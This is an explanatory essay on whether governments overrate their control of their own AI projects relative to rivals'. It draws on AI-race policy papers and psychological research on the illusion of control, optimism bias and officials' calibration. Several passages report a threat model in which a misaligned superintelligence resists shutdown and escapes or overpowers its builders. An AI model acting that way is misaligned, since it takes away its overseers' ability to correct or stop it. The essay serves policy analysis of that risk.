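# Overconfidence by states in controlling their own AI systems relative to rivals' systems

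## What is claimed about states, their own AI and their rivals' AI?

Several groups of researchers have proposed that states agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They worry mainly about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. A state could sign such an agreement and then race in secret, building the forbidden AI while hiding the work from the other parties. Some writers expect the danger itself to discourage secret racing, because a state that loses control of its AI suffers along with everyone else. The overconfidence objection is that fear of losing control will not restrain a government that believes it can control what it builds. According to the objection, governments and AI developers tend to regard their own projects as controllable and their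 rivals' projects as the danger.

The worry about control starts with how developers make AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that engineers do not write an AI system's behaviour by hand. An automated training process sets billions or trillions of numbers inside the system, and no one can adjust those numbers to give it a chosen goal. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, is therefore an open research problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would have an incentive to resist shutdown, since shutdown would thwart almost any aim it might have. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues,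 2026) lists expert estimates of the chance that loss of control ends in human extinction, which range from zero, from the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, to above 95 percent, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject.

### Why punishment may not be enough

Arms agreements usually rely on penalty-based deterrence, in which the risk of being caught and punished makes cheating not worthwhile. That risk may not be enough if a violator could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought, the "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain this advantage. A state in that position could easily neutralise its opponents' defences and shut down every other AI programme by force. The states that had threatened to punish it would no longer be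 able to. Penalties therefore have to take effect before the project succeeds, which requires other states to detect it early enough.

Inspectors might find most of what they look for and still miss enough to matter. A draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates a halt, would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored facilities. In MIRI's *Preventing covert ASI development in countries within our agreement* (2025), Scher guesses that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring. Scher thinks this is probably too few to be a major concern, but admits that nobody knows.

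The risk of losing control of a superintelligence looks attractive as a deterrent because nobody has to detect the project, agree on a response or carry one out, and a state can't escape the risk by hiding its work. The risk also applies when a project succeeds, which is when punishment is weakest, since only a project that produces a superintelligence can lose control of one. But it deters leaders only if they believe in it beforehand. A government that underestimates how hard a superintelligence is to control may not get a chance to correct its mistake, as it could after underestimating the effect of sanctions.

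Formal models of the AI race have mostly left out states' overconfidence in controlling their own AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a pause can serve a state's self-interest once the cost of losing control is high enough relative to the value of winning, and remarks that decisions depend on the cost players perceive, not the actual cost. But in its model, any state that races runs the same 15 percent risk of catastrophe and both states face the same objective cost, so the model does not represent a state that believes it is less likely than its rival to lose control. The paper leaves differing beliefs about the cost to future work.

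### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the most developed argument that the danger should hold states back. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue against proposals for an American crash programme to build superintelligence first by granting the proponents' assumptions and working out what else follows from them.

The case for racing depends on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states are reasonably rational, know about this advantage, and put their own survival first. If either is false, the case fails. For instance, if superintelligence brought only gradual gains, other states could keep pace with projects of their own.

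If both assumptions hold and the state that builds the system loses control of it, the system can overwhelm that state too, since it is able to overwhelm the armed forces of the great powers. The system's assumed power therefore makes the harm from losing control as large as the benefit of keeping it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption also makes the accident more likely. To confer a decisive advantage, the new system would have to outclass the world's militaries and every other advanced AI at the time. A slowly growing lead would probably not be enough, because rivals would see the result coming and intervene, or would catch up as the technology spread. A decisive advantage therefore suggests a very fast jump in ability, perhaps because AI has begun to automate AI research. Control methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones, and a fast jump leaves little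 time to invent replacements. Competition adds to the risk by drawing money and people away from research on control.

Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that do not depend on any loss of control: rivals might attack the project before it finished, and whoever controlled a superintelligence could overpower their own country's institutions. They therefore conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their illustrative numbers give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. On those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which fits their view that inspection could be enough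 even if it were far from perfect.

Katzke and Futerman's payoff for racing alone is as low as 2 only because it includes the risks of war, loss of control and domestic takeover. A government confident that it could control its own AI would assign a higher payoff. If that payoff exceeded 10, the value of mutual restraint, the trust dilemma would become the prisoner's dilemma that Katzke and Futerman reject.

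Katzke and Futerman's premises do not rule that government out either. The point about severity seems right, and close to true by definition. The point about likelihood is weaker. They say that they take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet they conclude by calling its probability high. Their reasoning supports the claim that loss of control is more likely if superintelligence arrives suddenly than if it does not. A minister could accept that and still put the risk to the national project at 2 percent. This is roughly the position of the dominance doctrine's adherents. Amadori and colleagues find that they largely agree with those who expect extinction about the speed and power of AI, but disagree with them about whether the operators will keep control.

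The argument is also about an open race, and it applies differently to secret racing. A state that secretly keeps racing after its rivals have stopped is under less pressure to hurry. If its project stays hidden, a slow lead need not provoke anyone, so a decisive advantage depends less on a sudden jump. However, Katzke and Futerman doubt that such a project could stay hidden. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of their argument, also points out that secrecy cuts a programme off from the open research and wide collaboration that hard technical problems need. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

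One of the paper's examples shows how a state might build superintelligence despite the risk of losing control. The United States is on the verge of building it and gives itself a 90 percent chance of controlling it, which leaves a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that threatens human survival. If it abstains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds because 10 percent is the lower risk. This decision doesn't depend on any mistake about control. An agreement with good inspections could change the decision by lowering the 20 percent risk to, for example, 5 percent. But a government that put its own risk at 2 percent would still build. Overconfidence could therefore lead a government to build when an accurate estimate would have led it to abstain. How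 overconfident a state would have to be to cheat on the agreement is a separate calculation.

### MIRI on why states would not cheat

MIRI's writers have a standing reply to the objection that states would cheat on a treaty. Part of it concerns inspection and enforcement, and part concerns motives. The argument about motives appears most plainly in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The supplement argues that a country would have no incentive to rush ahead if it understood the threat and how far any group is from making a superintelligence follow its operators' intent. Its leaders would want the treaty enforced because they would fear for their own lives. The supplement compares this to North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but, it says, has not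 used them on its enemies because its leaders know that a nuclear war has no winners. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher similarly says that AI has a "self-destructive aspect" which the subjects of earlier treaties do not necessarily share.

The North Korean case is less reassuring than it looks, because North Korea did cheat by building nuclear weapons. It could keep them without using them because a bomb in storage does not act by itself. With superintelligence, building it is the dangerous step, so the analogy works only for a leader who already believes this.

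Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who expect defection are picturing a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power against a 5 percent chance of everyone's death. They concede that some state might be reckless enough to take such a bet, or might believe that those are the odds, but they argue that the evidence points to something much closer to certain death. If a leader remains unpersuaded, they rely on threats from a coalition of powers that are persuaded, which is again penalty-based deterrence.

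So the reply about motives holds only if leaders share a particular, demanding belief. Scher and colleagues write that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should move governments to act. That may be right, but the United States goes ahead at the same figure in Katzke and Futerman's example. A risk can be large enough to make a state want an agreement but too small to stop it from cheating if it suspects that others are. The belief must also apply to "any group on the planet", which includes the leaders' own scientists, and the overconfidence objection is that leaders will make an exception for them.

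### Three claims in one objection

Stated loosely, the objection runs together three claims that need different evidence:

1. The state's own-risk estimate, the probability it gives to losing control of its own AI project, is too low.
2. Its rival-risk estimate, the probability it gives to a rival losing control of the rival's project, is higher than its own-risk estimate. The amount by which it is higher is the belief gap.
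3. The evidence does not justify that gap.

Any of these claims can be true without the others, except that a gap must exist before it can be justified or unjustified. Suppose the true risk is 30 percent for both sides. A state that estimates 5 percent for both itself and its rival greatly underestimates its own risk but has no belief gap. If it instead estimates 30 percent for itself and 60 percent for its rival, it has a large gap even though its estimate of its own risk is correct.

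There is no record of superintelligence projects from which to calculate a failure rate, so one cannot directly show that a government's or developer's estimate of the risk from its own AI is too low. The best available test is to check its calibration on nearer questions, such as how often its safeguards fail, by comparing the probabilities it stated with how often the events occurred. One can also compare its risk estimate with those of outside experts, but when these range from zero to above 95 percent, almost any estimate falls within the range.

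Showing that a state trusts its own control of AI more than a rival's is easier, at least in principle, than showing that it is overconfident, because it doesn't require knowing the true risk. The same officials would have to answer the same question about both projects, with the same assumptions about how capable the AI is and how fast it arrived. Their private assessments would be better evidence than speeches, since a government has reasons to praise its own laboratories and disparage a rival's whatever it believes.

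Whether a state is justified in thinking a rival more likely to lose control of its AI depends on what it knows about safeguards, testing and haste on each side. If two states each think the other is more likely to lose control, at least one of them is wrong. Both may still be reasonable, because each knows its own precautions in detail and very little about its rival's. But a state makes an error if it assumes that precautions it cannot see do not exist. Psychological findings that people overrate their own control over risks would make this error more likely, but they could not prove that a particular state had made it.

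A state's estimate of its own risk of losing control matters most for deterrence, because it affects how dangerous the state thinks cheating would be for itself. The belief gap distinguishes the objection from a claim that leaders are simply ignorant of the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect that policymakers without experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction and so underestimate the risk of losing control. Such leaders would give low estimates for every state, and explaining the danger to them might help. Leaders with a belief gap already understand the danger but attribute it to their rivals' AI. They may even see it as a reason to hurry, because a rival's runaway AI would threaten them too.

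### Fear of a rival's failure and fear of its success

A government may fear that a rival will lose control of its AI, or that the rival will keep control and use the AI to dominate everyone else. Only the first fear belongs to the belief gap. The two are easy to confuse, partly because "control" always means control by a particular party. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. A Chinese superintelligence that obeyed Beijing would be out of Washington's control, but this would not be loss of control in the sense used here.

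A rival has to keep control of its AI in order to dominate with it, so the more a government expects a rival to dominate, the lower it should estimate the risk that the rival will lose control. An official who warns that China must not get superintelligence first has therefore, on the face of it, given no evidence of believing that China is more likely than their own country to lose control, and may have given some against it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses a scheme in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, and lists existential risk from AI and an opponent's decisive strategic advantage as separate reasons for a state to act. Other discussions blend the two. A MIRI post on states outside the agreement reports the worry that countries will not give up a lead only for "less safety-conscious countries" to overtake them,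 which combines a fear about power with a fear about accidents.

Secret racing would not by itself prove overconfidence, because a state could estimate the risk from its own AI accurately and race anyway. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Rendall and colleagues repeat a similar warning, that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

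A state can also be right to believe that it controls its own AI better than its rivals control theirs. Projects differ in how much they spend on safety and how much they rush. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 research programmes on human-level general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A government would have some grounds for rating its own project safer than those. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued along these lines for the United States in 2024, saying that a healthy lead would let the country slow down at the critical moment and use the time to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of global AI dominance while showing little concern for alignment, and that a lead improves safety only if the country that holds it chooses to use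 it for that purpose.

A state can be right that its own AI is less likely to escape control than a rival's and still face a serious risk. If its chance of losing control is 10 percent and the rival's is 30, it is right to think itself the more careful of the two, but it still faces a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. When several states could each go ahead alone, the least cautious one decides the outcome for all of them, so a deterrent that relies on fear has to work on the most confident government.

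## Do people overrate their own control over risks?

If fear of losing control has to restrain even the most confident government, it matters how common unwarranted confidence is. Psychologists have studied such confidence for fifty years, mostly in students, lottery players and drivers. Their experiments can show whether and when people tend to overrate their own control over risks, and whether they also overrate other people's control.

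The illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate one's influence over an outcome. A government with this bias would underestimate the risk from its own AI systems. Optimism bias is the tendency to judge bad outcomes less likely for oneself than the evidence, or a comparison with others, justifies. Psychologists usually measure it by comparison with others, so it resembles the belief gap.

### Lottery tickets and life events

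The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the illusion of control in 1975 with six studies of games of chance. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe the best known of them. Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven picked their own card, and 26 got one from the experimenter. Just before the draw, Langer asked each worker how much they would sell their ticket back for. Those who had picked their card wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

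In another of the studies, some participants learned the three numbers on their ticket over successive days, while others learned all three at once. Langer then offered to exchange the ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over several days, 64 percent kept their ticket, compared with 32 percent of the others. Familiarity also mattered in an experiment that Chodzyńska (2020) describes, in which participants held one of 26 raffle tickets and Langer varied both whether they had chosen it and whether its markings were familiar. Langer concluded that choice, involvement, familiarity and competition lead people to treat chance as if it were skill.

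Engineers' work on safeguards affects what happens with an AI system, so a government that trusts this work does have some control over the outcome, unlike a player in a game of chance. Its mistake would be to overestimate that control. Clark and Wohl draw the same distinction between games of chance and poker or sports betting, where skill matters but players overestimate how much they have.

In a 1980 study by Neil Weinstein, 258 college students compared their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. The events included owning a home, living past 80, getting lung cancer and having a heart attack before 40. As a group, the students rated their own chances above average for good events and below average for bad ones. Any one student may be right about this, but a whole class can't be safer than its own average. The size of the bias depended partly on how controllable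 an event seemed.

Students' youth and good health might explain some of this, but Weinstein later found the same tendency in a random sample of 296 residents of central New Jersey. *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems* reports that their answers to a questionnaire on 32 hazards showed it in every age group, sex, level of education and occupation.

### Drivers and passengers

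Weinstein's students might have thought that bad things happen to other people, or that they could prevent bad things from happening to themselves. In 1993 the psychologist Frank McKenna devised a way to tell these beliefs apart by asking people how likely they were, compared with the average person, to be in a road accident as a driver and as a passenger. People who simply believe in their own good luck should feel safer than average in both roles, while people who trust their own control should feel safer only when driving.

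McKenna's participants thought themselves less likely than average to have an accident when they were driving, but not when someone else was. A second experiment compared accidents that drivers can do a lot to prevent, such as running into the car in front, with accidents that depend mostly on someone or something else, such as being hit from behind. Participants were again optimistic mainly about the accidents they could do a lot to prevent. McKenna concluded that the results supported the illusion of control and gave no support to a general optimism.

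The two explanations matter for the overconfidence objection because they predict different behaviour from states. Leaders who were optimistic in general would expect to come through safely no matter whose AI escaped, so they would worry little about a rival's project. Leaders who resembled McKenna's drivers would feel safe about the project they were running but not about a rival's. That is close to a belief gap, but McKenna's participants did not think they were in more danger than average as passengers. If officials follow the same pattern, they will underestimate the risk from their own project while estimating the risk from a rival's about right.

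Doğan, in a thesis on 307 drivers, also found that they rated their risk differently as drivers and as passengers. Drivers with a stronger illusion of control had been in more accidents, especially ones in which they had played an active part. In *The Optimism Bias and Traffic Accident Risk Perception*, DeJoy (1989) asked people to rate several kinds of accident and found that the more controllable they thought an accident was, the more optimistic they were about avoiding it. Optimism also grew with driving experience. If experience with AI has a similar effect, the engineers who have worked longest on AI systems may not be the most cautious about them.

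Perceived control probably explains only part of people's optimism about risks. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* reports a survey of more than 8,600 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Respondents thought they had a fair amount of control over whether they caught the virus but very little over how ill it would make them. Their optimism measured 0.80 standard deviations for infection and 0.35 for severity, and the difference in perceived control accounted for part of this gap. But they were still somewhat optimistic about severity, which fits badly with McKenna's conclusion that optimism disappears when perceived control does.

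The broadest evidence comes from *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* (Klein and Helweg-Larsen, 2002), which combined 27 independent samples. The more control people thought they had over an event, the more optimistic they were about it. The strength of this relationship depended on the participants' nationality, whether they were students, whether they were at particular risk, and how the researchers measured optimism. The size of the effect in one group is therefore a poor guide to its size in another, and governments are unlike the groups that psychologists usually recruit.

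People can rate their own risk as lower than others' because their estimate for themselves is low or because their estimate for others is high. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd's *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates* reviews the literature on which of these estimates various influences change. Perceived control appears mainly to change people's estimates of their own risk. This is worse for deterrence than if it mainly changed their estimates of others' risk, because deterrence depends mainly on how a state estimates its own risk.

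### Why people might overrate their control

One proposed explanation is that people judge their control from cues that usually accompany it. When someone intends a result, acts, and then gets the result, they infer that the action caused it. This works well enough for something like a light switch, but it fails when the result would have happened anyway, or when success so far depended on conditions that will change. Clark and Wohl note that frequent action combined with frequent good outcomes encourages this mistake, and that an early run of successes can too. A laboratory that has kept a series of weaker AI systems under control has had such a run. It also knows its own methods well, and can easily mistake that familiarity for knowledge that they will work on a much more capable system.

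People also take the absence of trouble so far as a sign that they are safe. In the New Jersey survey, Weinstein found that optimism was most common for hazards that people thought would have shown up already if they were going to. This belief was often wrong. Loss of control of a superintelligence has not shown up yet because nobody has built one.

Another explanation is that people know their own precautions in detail and tend to forget that others take precautions too. Weinstein tested this in the original 1980 research. One group of students listed the things that affected their own chances of experiencing eight events, and a second group read the lists. Reading them reduced the second group's optimism but did not eliminate it. Governments are in a worse position than the students because a rival has reasons to hide its laboratories' work, including work on safety.

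People may also learn less from bad news than from good. In 2011, Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked people to estimate their chance of suffering various misfortunes, told them how common each one was, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the misfortune was rarer than they had thought than when it was more common. If officials do the same, alarming test results will change their views less than reassuring ones. This is the least secure of these explanations, because the finding is disputed. Critics argue that the method can make unbiased people appear biased, and defenders reply that the bias remains after correcting for this.

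These errors also have different consequences. A state that confuses familiarity with control, or treats a lack of past accidents as a guarantee, underestimates its own risk, but this need not affect what it thinks of its rivals. Forgetting that rivals also take precautions can widen the belief gap even if the state has judged its own project correctly.

### Does choosing create the illusion?

Langer's result with the football cards became a textbook example, but it has held up poorly. The blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control (2015)* cites four experiments from 1995 in which Anton Kühberger and colleagues tried and failed each time to reproduce it and related findings. They also reported finding no successful replication of the football card study in the literature on social psychology and decision-making.

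Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran a much larger test in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, with 17 experiments and 10,825 participants. They began from a weakness in Langer's measure, which is that the price someone asks for a ticket doesn't directly show how likely they think it is to win. A person who picked a card may ask for more because they like the player on it, or because they dread selling it and then watching it win, even if they have no illusion about the odds.

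In the first seven experiments, participants either chose or were given numbers or colours in simple lotteries. Choosing made no difference to how likely they thought they were to win or to how much they bet. In one lottery, people had 50 cents to bet on the roll of a die, and they bet 21 cents on average whether or not they had chosen their numbers. Two experiments with identical-looking chocolates also found no effect. To check that their measures could detect an effect, Klusowski and colleagues ran a lottery in which some numbers had better odds. People who could choose their numbers bet 25 cents, compared with 20 cents for those who couldn't.

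An effect did appear when the researchers hid a prize in one of several boxes and asked for exact probabilities. With three boxes, people who had chosen their box gave it a 35.6 percent chance on average, compared with 32.1 percent among people who had been assigned one. However, the last two experiments suggest that choosing did not cause this difference. In these experiments, some participants gave their estimates before getting a box. Although they had been told that all three boxes had the same chance, 33 percent of participants in one experiment and 26 percent in the other gave unequal probabilities at that stage. People who had already chosen rated their favourite box no higher than people who had not yet chosen. A minority seem to have believed from the start that one box was lucky, and picked it when they could.

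*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people and found the same result. Unequal probabilities were given by 22.0 percent of those who had chosen a box, 22.2 percent of those who had been assigned one and 20.7 percent of those who did not yet have one. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about superstition, or on one about problem gambling, were more likely to give unequal probabilities.

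Some evidence points the other way. *The deployment of personal luck* (Wohl and Enzle, 2002) found that having a choice in a game of chance made people feel luckier and think they were more likely to win. A meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013), put the average effect across experiments at 0.62 standard deviations, which is moderate to large. But its studies measured such different things that they may not all concern the same phenomenon, and a pooled average cannot show whether choice in particular has an effect. The large preregistered experiments, whose designers fixed the analysis in advance, deserve more weight on that question.

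Clark and Wohl accept that choosing alone does little to create an illusion of control, but they argue that real gamblers choose birthdays and other special numbers because of beliefs they already hold, so the false belief exists even if choosing didn't produce it. Klusowski and colleagues leave open whether involvement, familiarity or competition causes the illusion. A national AI project has plenty of all three, as well as real skill, which the experiments with boxes deliberately removed.

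The objection about states therefore loses its most famous evidence but keeps its main support, which comes from risks that people can partly control. The result with the boxes also suggests another way overconfidence could arise. If people choose the option they already overrate, the governments that decide to build superintelligence will tend to be the ones that already thought they could control it. Even if governments were accurate on average, the ones that went ahead would still be overconfident. The average across all governments would then be a poor measure of overconfidence among those that deterrence has to stop.

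### How unbiased people can look optimistic

Harris and Hahn (2011) made a more basic criticism in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showing that Weinstein's kind of comparison can make a group of people look optimistic even when none of them is mistaken.

Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, use lung cancer, which about 6 percent of people in the UK get, to illustrate the problem. Suppose 100 people know their own futures and rate their chance of getting the disease on the usual scale, from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely).

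- Six people know that they will get it and circle +3, for a total of +18.
- Ninety-four know that they won't and modestly circle −1, for a total of −94.
- The average is (18 − 94) / 100 = −0.76.

A researcher would normally interpret an average of −0.76 as optimism bias, even though everyone has answered correctly. The ratings would cancel out only if the six unlucky people each circled a number close to +16, but the scale stops at +3. The problem is worse in small samples, which are more likely to include too few of the unlucky minority than too many. With five unlucky people instead of six, the average falls to −0.80.

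A third distortion arises because people who are unsure how common something is tend to guess toward the middle of the scale, and so overestimate how often rare misfortunes happen. Someone with good evidence that their own risk is low may overestimate it too, but by less than they overestimate the average risk, and so place themselves further below average than they should.

Klein and Helweg-Larsen found a link between perceived control and comparative optimism, but this doesn't show that the standard measure detects bias. When people can affect a risk, as with smoking, some take precautions and some don't, and the careful ones are right to say that they are safer than average. We would therefore expect a link like this even if people were unbiased.

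The driver and passenger comparison has the same weakness. If a small minority of bad drivers cause a large share of accidents, most drivers are safer than average and face only average risk when someone else drives. They could have given the answers McKenna reported without overrating their own control. Doğan's finding about accident records is harder to explain this way, because drivers who were right to trust their own control should have had fewer accidents, not more. The finding is only a correlation, but it is based on accidents and not just on drivers' opinions of one another.

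Harris and colleagues asked about rare good events because real optimism and the statistical distortion should affect those ratings differently. Optimists should expect more than their fair share of such events, whereas the distortion makes people look pessimistic, since most people correctly expect to miss out. In a study of 102 female students at Cardiff University, participants rated 40 events on a scale from −5 to +5. They rated themselves less likely than average to experience both the bad events, by 0.32 points, and the good ones, by 0.46 points. How common they thought an event was accounted for 58 percent of the variation in their ratings. How controllable it seemed added another 6 percent, and how much they wanted it to happen added nothing. Four further studies that controlled for the distortions also found no remaining optimism, and in two of them people overestimated the chance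 of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. If that carried over to AI, the severity of losing control would make officials more fearful.

Weinstein and three coauthors replied to these criticisms in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (Shepperd, Klein, Waters and Weinstein, 2013). They distinguish four types of unrealistic optimism and argue that the criticisms apply mainly to one, in which researchers infer a bias from how members of a group, on average, compare themselves with others. They add that even there the problems are less serious than they look. Researchers can avoid them by checking a person's estimate against that person's actual risk, or against what later happens to them. This reply seems right, but it is of limited use for superintelligence, which has no track record to check estimates against.

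Harris and colleagues most convincingly rule out wishful thinking, the idea that people rate bad events as unlikely because they want to avoid them. They leave open whether people neglect what is true of others, which would be an error of attention rather than desire. The distinction matters little for deterrence. A minister who puts the risk at 2 percent because the briefings cover only the home laboratory's safeguards is no more afraid than one who reached the same figure through wishful thinking.

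Their criticism does affect how to read governments' statements. If most AI projects are careful and a few are reckless, most governments that call their own project safer than average will be correct. A survey in which nearly every country said so would therefore be weak evidence of overconfidence. Direct comparisons between two rivals don't have this problem, because if each state thinks the other is more likely to lose control, they cannot both be right.

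### Three kinds of overconfidence and the effect of difficulty

In *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), Don Moore and Paul Healy argued that psychologists had been using "overconfidence" for three separate errors. Overestimation means thinking that one has performed better, or has more control, than one really has. Overplacement means wrongly believing oneself better than others at something. Overprecision means being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. A state that underestimates the risk from its own AI systems overestimates its control, and a state that believes without justification that it controls its systems better than rivals control theirs overplaces itself. A state is overprecise if it insists that its risk is between 1 and 3 percent when its evidence allows anything up to 50 percent.

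People can be overconfident about their own performance and underconfident about how it compares with others'. Moore and Healy gave people ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy and some very hard, and asked them to guess their own score and another participant's. On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than others.

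Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about themselves and even less about everyone else. Suppose someone expects a typical score of *m* before a quiz, and then takes it and actually scores *x*. Their impression of how it went moves their guess about themselves most of the way from *m* toward *x*. It also tells them something about how hard the quiz was, so it moves their guess about others, but by less:

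- guess for oneself = *m* + *a*(*x* − *m*)
- guess for others = *m* + *b*(*x* − *m*), where 0 < *b* < *a* < 1

People can misjudge their own scores and how they compare with others without being vain. Let *m* be 5, *a* be 0.75 and *b* be 0.5. Someone who gets only 1 question right on a hard quiz will guess 2 for themselves and 3 for others, so they overestimate their own score but place themselves below everyone else. Someone who gets 9 right on an easy quiz will guess 8 for themselves and 7 for others, so they underestimate their own score but place themselves above everyone else.

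*Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* (Kruger and Burrus, 2004) reports a similar reversal for life events. It found that people are too optimistic about rare misfortunes compared with others and too pessimistic about common ones, because they think about how likely the event is for themselves and neglect that it is about as likely for everybody. So an official who thinks that loss of control is rare should tend to rate the home project as safer than the rival's, while one who thinks that it happens to nearly everyone who builds a superintelligence should tend to rate the home project as more dangerous.

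Moore and Healy found that people tend to place themselves below others on hard tasks, and controlling a superintelligence may be among the hardest anyone has attempted. This counts against a belief gap only if governments notice the difficulty. People taking a quiz notice it at once because they don't know the answers. With superintelligence, the difficulty may stay hidden until the system exists, and until then a government judges from weaker systems that mostly follow instructions.

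Under the same formula, the belief gap depends on how accurately a laboratory's experience reflects the risk. Suppose the true risk of losing control is 80 percent for any project, and a government begins by assuming 40 percent for everyone. If its laboratory's experience points to the true 80 percent, its estimate of its own risk rises to 70 percent and its estimate of its rival's risk to 60, a belief gap of minus 10 points. If the laboratory's work on weaker systems goes smoothly and suggests a risk of only 4 percent, although the task is just as hard, the own-risk estimate falls to 13 percent and the rival-risk estimate to 22. The belief gap is then 9 points, and the government underrates its own risk by 67 points.

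In the example where the difficulty is obvious, the government still underestimates its own risk by 10 points, but a 70 percent chance of catastrophe should frighten almost anyone. Hard tasks are therefore a poor argument against the overconfidence objection. They remove the belief gap only when the government recognizes the difficulty. In that case it is likely to fear its own project anyway, while the danger comes from hard tasks that the government thinks are easy.

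Other evidence also gives some reason to expect overplacement. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) combined 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants and found that people strongly tend to rate themselves above their average peer, by 0.78 standard deviations. The tendency was stronger for personality traits than for abilities, so a government might overrate how responsible it is more than it overrates its engineers' skill. But these are mostly ordinary people's ratings of everyday qualities, so studies of security officials and AI developers are a closer test.

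Overprecision, which Moore and Healy found to be the most persistent of the three errors, would make a low estimate harder to correct. A government that is sure of its 2 percent estimate may treat a bad test as a fluke, when the same test might have led it to revise a rough guess sharply. The sudden jump that Katzke and Futerman describe would make this worse, because nearly all of a project's experience by then would come from weaker systems that it could control.

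## Are national security officials overconfident too?

Unlike the students and drivers in studies of overconfidence, the officials who would decide whether a state builds superintelligence have spent their careers studying other governments, and they have staff to check their reasoning. Scholars disagree about whether this makes them better judges of risk. Realists, who explain international politics by states' pursuit of power and security, usually assume that high stakes push officials toward accurate judgments. Political psychologists expect officials to be overconfident like other people, and some scholars think professional caution makes them underconfident.

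### A test of 1,894 officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports the largest test so far. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners while they attended advanced military colleges. About three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true. Most were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

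Statements that officials thought 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time, and statements that they thought 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman compared them with paid online volunteers who took one of the same surveys, and with members of the public who made forecasts for a research programme called the Good Judgment Project:

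| Stated probability | True for officials | True for online volunteers | True for Good Judgment forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials knew something, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But they were so overconfident that 68 percent of them scored worse on a standard measure of error than if they had answered "50 percent" to every question. Reading for two minutes about earlier groups' overconfidence reduced the average error from 0.291 to 0.274, which was still worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by always answering "50 percent".

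Friedman measured what Moore and Healy call overprecision, which pushes estimates toward 0 or 100 percent. Officials will therefore underestimate the risk of losing control if they think it unlikely and overestimate it if they think it likely. Overprecision can widen an existing belief gap, for example by turning estimates of 40 and 60 percent into 20 and 80, but it doesn't create one by itself because it affects estimates for both countries' projects.

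Friedman also found that officials tended to believe whichever statement they were asked about, which bears more directly on the belief gap. For example, some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to each pair of questions like these should add up to no more than 100 percent, but across 280 pairs they added up to an average of 110 percent.

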